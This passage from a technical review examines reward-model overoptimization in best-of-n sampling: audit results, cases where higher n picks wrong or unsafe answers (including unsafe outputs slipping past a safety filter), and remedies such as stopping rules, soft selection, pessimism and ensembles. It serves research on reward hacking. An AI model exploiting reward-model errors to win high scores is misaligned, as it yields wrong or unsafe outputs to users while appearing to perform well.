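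A large reward model did not guarantee good results. Nemotron, by far the largest of the 13, failed, while several models with 8 billion parameters did not. Frick and colleagues report their best ranking accuracy on MBPP+, 74%, for OffsetBias, an 8-billion-parameter model. They had already noted in 2024 that many reward models "over-optimize" on this benchmark, but their description is looser than the strict definition, which only one model met.

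All six reward models ranked programs about as well as chance or worse, so the failures were not limited to a few extreme answers, and an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed them. A reward model can in principle rank most answers well and still fail on the ones it scores highest, but a pool of 32 answers offers little chance to observe this.

Results also depended on which policy wrote the programs. With programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the eighth that Eurus scored highest was correct 13.0 points more often than average, and accuracy fell by only 1.1 points from its peak. With programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top eighth was correct 12.7 points less often than average, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points. For the other five failing reward models, the top eighth was also better than average with some policies and worse with others. A reward model that works on one policy's programs therefore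 may not work on another's.

### What the test could have missed

Best-of-n accuracy can fall as n grows even when the top-ranked eighth of answers is more accurate than average. Suppose that 43% of the answers in the lower three quarters of the ranking are correct, 80% in the next eighth and 60% in the top eighth, for an average of 50%. Best-of-n accuracy then peaks at 63% around n = 9 and falls to 60% by n = 32.

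The test for a rise and fall might also miss this three-point loss. Eurus's confidence interval extends about four points on either side of the estimate, so a three-point loss with the same uncertainty would not count as statistically supported. The results are good evidence against large falls outside programming, but not against small ones.

The main result changed little when Gui and colleagues used more or fewer answers than the top eighth. With the top two answers instead of the top four, the same six combinations failed, and so did one on GPQA. With the top eight, five of the six still failed, and the result for Eurus rose just above zero.

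The 52 combinations outside programming are not 52 independent successes, because the reward models scored the same answers and many public reward models are closely related. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a widely used leaderboard, shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

The small n is the most important limitation because, as Gui and colleagues proved, no finite pool can rule out a fall at larger n. If a reward model is wrong about the 1 in 1,000 answers it scores highest, best-of-n picks one of them 3% of the time at n = 32, 33% at n = 400 and 96% at n = 3,200. A reward model could therefore pass this test and still produce a fall like the one Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 samples. Stopping at n = 32 would also have missed the fall that one process reward model produced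 by n = 128 in the *AgentV-RL* experiments.

### Normal input up to n = 256

The second test by Gui and colleagues, described earlier, went up to n = 256 and showed no statistically supported fall when the input included the question. The full results show how large a fall could have gone undetected.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Best n | Loss by n = 256, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
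| MATH-500 | Skywork, 1 billion | 24 | 0.5 | −1.8 to 2.8 |
| MATH-500 | Skywork, 3 billion | 160 | 0.1 | −0.9 to 1.2 |
| MATH-500 | Skywork, 4 billion | 256 | None | None |
| MATH-500 | Tulu, 8 billion | 64 | 0.5 | −1.2 to 2.2 |
| GSM8K | Skywork, 1 billion | 12 | 0.7 | −0.3 to 1.7 |
| GSM8K | Skywork, 3 billion | 12 | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 |
| GSM8K | Skywork, 4 billion | 24 | 0.3 | −0.4 to 1.0 |
| GSM8K | Tulu, 8 billion | 16 | 0.3 | −0.6 to 1.3 |

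Seven of the eight curves peaked before n = 256, but the losses afterward were tiny. On a nearly flat curve, small random differences determine which n looks best. The early peaks on GSM8K could reflect a real decline of about a point, or noise that all four curves share because the reward models scored the same answers.

The intervals do rule out a large fall. On GSM8K, the data are compatible with a loss of at most 1.7 points, whereas Yu and colleagues, using a different policy and reward model, found a loss of nearly eight points by n = 512. That difference is too large to be random variation, so it must come from how the experiments were designed.

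### When the reward model doesn't see the question

The only clear fall in this second test came when the Tulu model received the answers to the MATH-500 problems without the questions. Further tests showed that the missing questions aren't enough to explain the fall.

Removing the question also changed the role of the answer. The answer is normally the assistant's reply to the user's question, but in the answer-only version it became the user's message, and there was no reply. This is an unusual input for a reward model designed to score an assistant's replies.

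To separate the two changes, Gui and colleagues restored the normal layout in two ways, using either the fixed text "[Question omitted]" or the question from a different problem as the user's message. They tested every version with the Tulu model and the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model.

| Reward model | Input | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Loss by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 points |
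| Tulu | Answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Tulu | Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Tulu | Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 point |
| Skywork | Question and answer | 81.2% | 256 | None |
| Skywork | Answer only | 79.9% | 256 | None |
| Skywork | Placeholder and answer | 79.2% | 256 | None |
| Skywork | Wrong question and answer | 63.9% | 8 | 2.3 points |

Most of the Tulu model's fall disappeared when the placeholder replaced the question. The confidence interval for the remaining loss is −0.7 to 2.3 points, below the interval of 3.2 to 8.8 points for the answer-only version. Both versions lacked the question, so missing content can't explain the whole fall. The Skywork model ranked answers almost as well without the question as with it, perhaps because a worked solution usually repeats much of the problem.

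The Skywork model ranked answers much less accurately with a wrong question than with no question. Its loss of 2.3 points was not quite statistically significant, with an interval from −0.3 to 4.8 points. The Tulu model's ranking accuracy was almost as low with a wrong question as with no question, but its loss was much smaller. Overall ranking accuracy therefore doesn't determine how far results will fall.

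The unusual layout doesn't fully explain the fall either, because none of the four reward models showed a supported fall on GSM8K when they received only the answer. The Tulu model lost 0.2 points there, even though its ranking accuracy was slightly lower than on MATH-500. Putting both the question and the answer in the user's message would be a useful further test, because it would change the layout without removing any content.

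Although the cause of this result is uncertain, developers should still test the complete system as they intend to run it, because a mistake in how software passes answers to a reward model can make an otherwise safe n harmful.

### Why other studies found more falls

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers' choice of settings. Gui and colleagues tested every reward model in a public dataset on every task. Yu and colleagues were developing a remedy for reward hacking, and could demonstrate it only in settings where ordinary best-of-n fails. Their results show that large falls can happen, but are weak evidence of how often they do.

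The same caution applies to *APLOT* (2025), which introduces a method for training reward models. It compared reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on 40,000 preference pairs. The models ranked answers to 300 chat prompts unlike those in their training data, and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model served as the gold model. Gold scores for several of the older training methods leveled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2 nats (about n = 19), while scores for the new method kept rising.

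These results suggest that falls may be more common in chat than in the audit's tasks, which all have answers that a program can check. They agree with *AlpacaFarm*, which found a best n of about 16 with human judges. But the gold model is one of the 13 reward models in the audit, and its ranking accuracy was only 59% on MBPP+ and 53% on GPQA. It may be more accurate on chat answers, but it is still an imperfect substitute for human opinion.

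*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that reward-model errors dominate when n exceeds about 64 to 256, and accuracy then levels off or falls. Measured results vary too much for one range to fit all systems. Eurus peaked at n = 2 on MBPP+, Cobbe and colleagues' verifier kept helping up to 400 samples, and Lightman and colleagues' process reward model was still improving results at 1,860.

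### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved since those in the audit. Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 family on 26 million preference pairs, some of which they collected because they resembled pairs an early version had misjudged. On the correctness tasks of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, the new 4-billion-parameter model scored 74.7% and the new 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 68.3%, compared with 62.5% for an earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. Since the audit's failures all involved poor ranking accuracy, this improvement should make early falls less common, but these scores are not direct evidence about large n.

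Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* how much a newer reward model can change the result. They sampled up to 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses. A safety model removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model selected one of the rest. A second safety classifier then checked the selected answer.

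With one answer per prompt, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe according to the second classifier. With an older reward model, the unsafe share of selected answers rose to 13.4% at n = 256. When Wachi and colleagues instead used the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, the share fell to 6.8%. Both tests used the same answers, filter and safety labels, so the difference came from how the two reward models ranked the answers.

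An unsafe answer could win in two ways. In 1.6% of cases at n = 256, no safe answer had passed the filter, so even a perfect reward model could not have chosen one. The second way was for an unsafe answer to outscore every safe one when at least one safe answer had passed. This happened 11.7% of the time with the older reward model and 5.3% with the newer one.

A lower unsafe share at n = 256 does not guarantee safety at larger n. If 1% of a policy's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, best-of-n will return one of them 63% of the time at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. A filter that misses few unsafe answers in ordinary sampling can therefore become unreliable when best-of-n selects from many samples.

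Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports good results with a learned scoring model, which helped to choose an answer after Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced several independent chains of reasoning. With computation equivalent to 256 samples, Claude answered 84.8% of GPQA questions correctly. Accuracy continued to improve beyond what majority voting could achieve.

This result is stronger than one might expect from the public reward models. None of those that Frick and colleagues compared ranked more than 59% of GPQA answer pairs correctly. The policies and answers differ between the two experiments, and Anthropic does not explain how it trained its scoring model. Anthropic's experiment covers only one benchmark, and the company did not include the method in the released version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

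### Language models as judges

A general language model can also score answers if it is told what to look for. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two such judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, to select answers to medical and scientific questions. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the selected answers.

Results improved steadily with n. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points at n = 4 and 17.2 points at n = 40, and selection beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The average grade of all the samples was barely higher than that of a single answer, so the gain came from the judges' choices.

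Unlike most reward models, the paper's judges scored answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question, such as facts that a good medical answer should mention. A judge that knows the criteria in advance has less room to reward an irrelevant feature such as length. The final answers were also graded with rubrics. The grader belongs to the same model family as one of the judges, so the two may share errors. The result is good evidence for selection with detailed criteria up to n = 40, but it doesn't establish whether the answers satisfy needs that the rubrics omit.

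Zhang and colleagues also used the judges to guide beam search. A larger search gave better results than a smaller one in every setting, but it did not always beat a single answer generated without search. On science questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 55.1 without search. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it scored 40.5 when the search considered four continuations at each step and 51.0 when the search considered 20.

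### Robot control

The same selection problem can arise when the candidates are physical actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a policy that controls a simulated robot arm. The policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted which would make the most progress without breaking a safety rule. The researchers made the simulator's predictions inaccurate by adding noise to the positions of objects or by making the arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

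On average across 60 task settings and the three kinds of error, a larger n still helped slightly. The robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely with one candidate and 47.0% with 75. With an accurate simulator, it completed 49.8%. The errors therefore removed about half of the possible gain.

Results did get worse on some groups of tasks. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, the rate of safe completion on the hardest tasks near human hands fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. The difference is only six attempts out of 50, and Khattar and colleagues selected this example because it showed the effect, so it is weak evidence of a fall in that group.

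Their analysis of individual choices is more convincing. They saved 75 candidate actions from each decision, discarded those that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe, and chose the best of the rest. When they considered only the first five candidates, 95 of the chosen actions were actually unsafe. With all 75, the number rose to 161. The larger pool contained more unsafe actions that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe, and filtering on those predictions could not remove them.

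This experiment used artificial errors, so it doesn't show how often learned scores fail in robotics. Khattar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bakshi and Bose that used rewards learned from human preferences. In that study, planning with the learned reward reduced actual task performance by as much as 76%, and best-of-n could do worse than taking a single action.

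## Can the fall be delayed or prevented?

In most experiments so far, the fall could be delayed or prevented. The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller n, but finding the right n requires labeled answers. Other remedies include sometimes returning a lower-scoring answer, penalizing atypical answers, and combining several reward models. Most of these avoid the loss after the peak, but fewer raise the peak.

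### Finding the best n from labeled answers

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the n at which true quality stops rising. It needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true quality. It first replaces each proxy score with the answer's position u in the ranking, from 0 to 1. It then solves

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The left side is the slope of V(n), the average true quality of the selected answers. The factor 1 + n log u is positive only above u = e^(−1/n), which is 0.82 for n = 5, so quality near the top of the ranking gets positive weight and quality below it gets negative weight. For the earlier example of a reward model with a bad top 1%, the solution is n = 5.4. HedgeTune rounds this to 5, which is the true peak.

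A zero slope can also mark the bottom of a dip. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their theorem that the curve turns at most once, but the theorem is too general as stated, so a user should also check the whole curve before trusting the result.

Gui and colleagues tested a similar stopping rule on prompts they had not used to set it. They split the prompts for each task in half. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scoring of 32 answers were correct less often than average. If so, they found the best n on that half and used it as a cap on the other half; otherwise they kept n at 32. They then swapped the halves.

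The rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across the 65 combinations of reward model and task, compared with always using n = 32 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.68). On the six combinations with a bad top eighth, the average gain was 9.2 points. These six account for essentially all of the overall gain, since 9.2 × 6/65 is 0.85. For several of them the best n was 1, so the cap amounted to not using the reward model.

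Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which cases needed a cap almost as well as the quality of the top answers did. Given a random case in which a cap helps and a random case in which it doesn't, the quality of the top answers correctly distinguished the two 98.3% of the time, and ranking accuracy 97.2% of the time.

### When does a user have true labels?

Stopping rules are most useful when someone can check answers to a sample of problems but not to new ones, since a user who could check every new answer would not need a learned reward model. The sample could consist of exam questions with published solutions, or programming tasks for which an engineer has already written tests.

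Labels for chat are much more expensive. Five hundred prompts with 32 answers each would take 16,000 human judgments. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a language-model judge, or with a reward model that is more accurate but too slow for everyday use. The quality of the chosen n then depends on the accuracy of that judge or reward model.

The labeled answers should come from the same policy, reward model and kind of task as the intended use, because the turnover point can change with any of these. They also can't justify an n larger than the labeled pool. Choosing a method by difficulty, as described earlier, tries to avoid the compromise of using a single n for all prompts.

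### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λs) for an answer with score s. At λ = 0 all n answers are equally likely. As λ grows, higher-scoring answers become more likely and the rule approaches plain best-of-n.

The table applies this to three answers to the problem about Jeff and Brad. The correct answer is 80, but the reward model gives a higher score to the answer 400.

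| λ | Chance of 400 (score 0.90) | Chance of 80 (score 0.70) | Chance of 75 (score 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.2 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| 4 | 65% | 29% | 6% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Raising λ makes an answer more likely to be selected if it scores above the current average of the selected answers, and less likely if it scores below. The correct answer's chance of being selected is therefore greatest when that average is 0.70, at about λ = 1.2. HedgeTune uses the general form of this condition, which is that at the best λ, the true quality of the selected answers has zero covariance with their position in the ranking.

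Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n in two settings. In one, they built an artificial flaw into the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50 onward, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n.

In the second, more realistic setting, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. A reward model from the *AlpacaFarm* project labeled the pairs and also served as the gold model. They then ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When plain best-of-n passed its peak, soft selection with a well-chosen λ stayed at the peak value. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was 0, which ignores the proxy.

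Gui and colleagues compared their cap with a soft rule based on ranks. Soft selection gained 9.2 points on the six bad combinations, as much as the cap, but only 0.68 points on average over all 65. This implies that it lost an average of about 0.2 points on the other 59, where the cap usually left best-of-32 unchanged. The overall difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

In robot control, Khattar and colleagues tried four degrees of softness in selecting among 75 candidate actions. Selection that was too sharp favored actions with overestimated scores, while selection that was too soft ignored useful scores. No setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of simulator error, and they describe softer selection as a modest remedy.

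### Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses n at random by drawing a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adding one, then runs ordinary best-of-n. It is meant to approximate exponential tilting, which gives the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence but is impractical to sample from directly. When scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of exponential tilting.

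This makes Best-of-Poisson an efficient way to raise the proxy score, but it doesn't protect against the proxy's errors. The true quality of its output is an average of V(n) over different values of n, so it cannot exceed V at the best single n. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose and then fell as it did for best-of-n, and μ also needed tuning. Yu and colleagues also judge its improvement over best-of-n to be limited. They suggest that best-of-n already keeps KL divergence small unless n is enormous.

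### Voting among the top-ranked answers

For tasks with a final answer, a user can let only the highest-scoring samples vote. In the earlier example with six samples, the answers from highest-scoring to lowest were 400, 80, 80, 75, 75, 75. Plain best-of-n returns 400 and a vote among all six returns 75, which are both wrong. A vote among the top three or four returns the correct answer, 80.

On grade-school math problems, Cobbe and colleagues took a vote among the solutions their verifier ranked highest. With 100 samples per problem, voting worked best among the top three to five. With 3,200 samples, it worked best among about the top 30, so the best share of samples to include fell from 3–5% to about 1%.

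Whether accuracy can fall at large n depends on how the number of voters changes with n. If exactly five samples always vote, they come from a smaller top fraction of the ranking as n grows, and eventually all five may be overrated. Accuracy should level off instead if the top 1% always vote, because the vote converges to the most common answer in that group. The method needs labeled problems to choose the number of voters, but otherwise takes almost no extra work.

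### Limiting how much selection can favor any answer

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It separates the number of samples N from the strength of selection, which a second setting, β, controls. The method has three steps:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average amount by which scores exceed t, counting answers below t as zero, equals β.
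3. Go through the answers in turn and accept one with score s with probability (s − t)/(1 − t), if 1 is the highest possible score. Never accept an answer below t. Return the first accepted answer.

The third step is an example of rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by randomly discarding some of them. For the three answers in the table above and β = 0.3, the threshold is 0.35, because the scores 0.90 and 0.70 exceed it by 0.55 and 0.35, which average 0.3 over the three answers, counting the third as zero. The method accepts the answer 400 with probability 85% and the answer 80 with probability 54%, and it never accepts 75. If it continues until it accepts an answer, it returns 400 with probability 61% and 80 with probability 39%.

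An answer's chance of selection grows linearly with how far its score exceeds the threshold, whereas in soft best-of-n it grows exponentially. The linear growth limits how much the method can favor any single answer. With scores between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than about 1 + 1/β times as likely as it was under the policy.

In an earlier example, one answer in 10,000 was worthless but got a perfect score, and best-of-10,000 drew at least one such answer 63% of the time. With β = 0.1, InferenceTimePessimism makes such answers at most 11 times as likely as they are in a single draw, so it returns one at most 0.11% of the time, however many samples it draws.

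### What does the guarantee promise?

The paper measures the method's shortfall against a better policy, using the reward model's average squared error ε² and the coefficient C, which is larger when good answers are harder to find. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is at most

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

Unlike the best-of-n bound, this one doesn't grow with the number of samples, N, and it holds for every N above roughly 1/β. A large β keeps the method too close to the original policy (the second term), while a small β exposes it to the reward model's errors (the third term).

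If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.003, and each of the three terms is then about 0.03. No method can do much better than this in the worst case, however much computation it uses. Reaching this level takes roughly √C/ε samples, or about 300, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The paper calls the method "scaling-monotonic", but according to a footnote, results can still fall as N grows if they start out better than the bound requires. They can't fall below the guaranteed level.

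### Is InferenceTimePessimism too conservative?

The paper compares the method with plain best-of-n on mathematics and other questions, using up to 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows its results with Mistral-7B as the policy. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy from a single sample, so a rise from 40% to 44% counts as 10%.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-8,192 |
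|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion | +4.2% | −12.1% | +10.3% | −20.1% |
| Gemma-based, 2 billion | +25.4% | +22.5% | +46.2% | +47.5% |
| Llama-based, 3 billion | +57.3% | +58.3% | +129.6% | +133.1% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +53.2% | +63.7% | +91.4% | +102.1% |

With the weakest reward model, InferenceTimePessimism turned substantial losses into small gains. With ArmoRM, plain best-of-n did better than InferenceTimePessimism. The gap on GSM8K is large compared with the standard errors of about 1.8 points, while the gap on MATH is about one standard error. Best-of-n with ArmoRM also did better on GSM8K for the three other policies, but only by about one point.

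The comparison favors pessimism because it uses the best β for each case but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. With a well-chosen n, the two methods performed similarly, as the paper's theory predicts for tasks with right or wrong answers. The paper suggests that pessimism might have a clearer advantage if graders also judged the reasoning.

Yu and colleagues object that the method is too conservative in practice because it limits every rare answer in the same way, whether or not the reward model is likely to have misjudged it. The ArmoRM results support this objection, and the appendix of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* suggests a reason. On one GSM8K problem, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer. Best-of-n with enough samples would always solve that problem, and being more conservative could only make the result worse. A smaller β brings the method closer to best-of-n,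 so part of the gap may come from the range of β values tested.

The same paper found that the method was fairly robust to the choice of β, although avoiding a fall entirely usually required tuning. InferenceTimePessimism therefore still needs some labeled answers for the best results. Its main advantage is that a user can increase N after tuning without finding a new stopping point.

### Adjusting the rule to each prompt

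*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the scores to decide how strongly to select. For each prompt, the method scales the scores to between 0 and 1 and estimates what share of answers score near the maximum. It models the share within a distance u of the maximum as u^(1/κ), so 0.01% of answers are within 0.01 of the maximum when κ = 0.5, compared with 10% when κ = 2.

When top scores are rare, Best-of-Tails uses weights close to the exponential ones of soft best-of-n. When many answers score near the maximum, it uses weights closer to the linear ones of InferenceTimePessimism. In between, it can use weights from the family

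[1 + (α − 1)x]^(1/(α−1)),

where x is a scaled score. This is exponential as α approaches 1 and linear at α = 2. At x = 4, the weight is about 55 in the exponential case, 9 at α = 1.5 and 5 in the linear case.

The argument for adjusting the rule is that stronger selection raises the proxy score but also increases exposure to its errors. Suppose a user picks uniformly at random from the top 1% of answers instead of the top 10%. Hsu and colleagues' bound on the possible harm from reward-model errors then grows by a factor of 3.2, whatever κ is. The average proxy score rises by 0.14 if κ = 0.5, which may be worth the risk, but by only 0.003 if κ = 2.

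Hsu and colleagues call the case with many high scores "heavy-tailed". The term has a different meaning in an earlier section, where heavy-tailed errors give a few answers extremely high scores.

Best-of-Tails reports better results than fixed rules in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference tasks, for a range of policies and reward models. Adjusting the rule to the shape of the scores needs no true labels for a new prompt, which would be a considerable advantage. But the shape doesn't show which high-scoring answers are correct. When Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a cap would help, it identified the right case only 35.5% of the time, worse than chance. Their measure was simpler than the one in Best-of-Tails, and their dataset lacked the information needed to test that method, so the result casts doubt on Best-of-Tails but doesn't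 refute it.

### Penalizing untypical answers

Yu and colleagues keep plain best-of-n as the selection rule but change the scores. Their method, called caution, subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look unlike the policy's usual ones.

A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the activations in the first ten layers of the reward model, using up to 5,000 of the policy's own answers to GSM8K training problems. The predictor is accurate on answers like these and less accurate on unusual ones, so its squared error measures how unusual an answer is and can serve as the penalty. In reinforcement learning, researchers have used the same kind of error as a bonus that encourages a system to explore unfamiliar situations.

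Training the predictor requires prompts but no correct answers. During selection, calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the answers with the reward model. The table compares the reward model alone, the penalty alone and the two combined.

| Benchmark | Method | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
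| GSM8K | Combined | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Combined | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Combined | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model's scores raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points. Accuracy still fell by 1.5 points after the peak. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone did best, so adding the reward model's scores made selection worse.

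The results depend on using the reward model's own activations. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to match a randomly initialized network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors reproduced the activations with about half the error of smaller ones but led to lower GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues' explanation is that an accurate predictor also reproduces the activations of unusual answers and so fails to flag them.

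The penalty also filters out misformatted answers, which probably accounts for some of the gain. When Yu and colleagues added the penalty, the wrong answer to the laundry problem fell from first to 996th among 1,000 answers, but it was also misformatted. Comparing the penalty with a program that only discards misformatted answers would show how much the penalty improves the choice between sound and unsound reasoning.

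A penalty on untypical answers could also reject good ones. The process reward model of Lightman and colleagues identified a correct solution that the policy produced only once in 1,000 attempts. Whether the penalty would reject such a solution depends on whether only its result is rare or the solution is also unusual for the reward model.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats plain best-of-n in a simplified setting. The true reward depends on a few features that the reward model has learned correctly, but the reward model also responds to irrelevant features. As n grows, caution approaches the best possible reward, while best-of-n achieves only a fixed fraction of it. However, all scores in this setting follow bell curves, so plain best-of-n keeps improving too. The theorem therefore explains why caution could do better, but not how it prevents a fall.

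Adding soft selection, Best-of-Poisson or InferenceTimePessimism to caution gave results about as stable on GSM8K as caution alone, which suggests that the remedies overlap.

Regularized best-of-n, from Jinnai and colleagues, penalizes atypical answers without training a predictor. It adds a bonus to each answer's score for its average similarity to the other samples, so an answer unlike the others needs a higher proxy score to win. The number of comparisons grows with the square of n, from 496 pairs at n = 32 to more than 130,000 at n = 512. Yu and colleagues consider this impractical even at moderate n, although comparing stored representations of the answers takes much less compute than generating the answers.

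### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores every answer with several reward models, because an answer that one model overrates may not be overrated by the others. The simplest rule averages the scores. More conservative rules take the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the scores differ.

How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its reward models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models overrates 1% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three overrate only one answer in a million. When each answer is judged by the lowest of its three scores, these answers would become common among the winners only as n approaches a million, rather than 100 with a single model. If all three models overrate the same 1%, the ensemble is no better than one model.

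In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported that conservative rules practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n and improved results by up to 70%. The ensemble members differed in their random seeds. A gold model scored the results, so mistakes it shared with the ensemble were not counted.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, some errors survived because every member had learned the same misleading pattern from the preference data. This supports the view that some wrong answers score highly because of learned biases rather than random error.

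Ensembles also require more compute, since the user must train and run several models. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes them impractical for organizations that train only one reward model for each kind of task.

Improving a single scorer avoids some of the computation an ensemble needs. More preference data, or training on solutions that an earlier version wrongly scored highly, can correct errors that ensemble members would share. The scorer can also reason before it gives a score, as the verifiers in *AgentV-RL* do. With the largest of these verifiers, accuracy was still rising at n = 128.

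### Which remedies raise the peak?

Stopping at the best n reaches the peak but cannot raise it. Soft selection and InferenceTimePessimism can raise it in principle, but only by a limited amount. Like best-of-n, they never give a higher-scoring answer a smaller chance of being chosen than a lower-scoring one. Any such rule is equivalent to choosing how large a top share of the ranking to keep, possibly at random, and then picking from that share with equal probability. On average, it can do no better than picking this way from the top share with the highest average quality.

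The earlier example of a reward model with a bad top 1% shows how tight this limit can be. In that example, 40% of answers scored below the median are correct, compared with 80% of those between the median and the 99th percentile and 10% of those in the top 1%. The table gives the highest accuracy each method can reach in this example. It assumes that scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and that the methods other than best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson have a very large pool of answers to choose from.

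| Method, with its best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Soft selection | 74.1% |
| Best-of-Poisson | 74.3% |
| Plain best-of-n, n = 5 | 75.3% |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 77.3% |
| Even pick from the top half | 78.6% |
| Best-of-n after removing the bad top 1% | 80.0% |

Soft selection prevents a collapse at large n but does slightly worse than best-of-5. InferenceTimePessimism does slightly better than best-of-5, though another reward model could change the order. No rule that follows the ranking can exceed 78.6%, because it can't avoid the bad answers at the top without also giving up good ones below them.

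Caution and ensembles can exceed this limit because they change the ranking. Voting among the top answers can also exceed it, because agreement between samples is further evidence of correctness. The experiments are consistent with this difference. InferenceTimePessimism roughly matched well-tuned best-of-n, while caution raised the peak on all three of its benchmarks. But a new ranking helps only if it is more accurate than the old one. A penalty that removes sound but unusual answers, or an ensemble whose members share a bias, can leave the peak unchanged or lower it.
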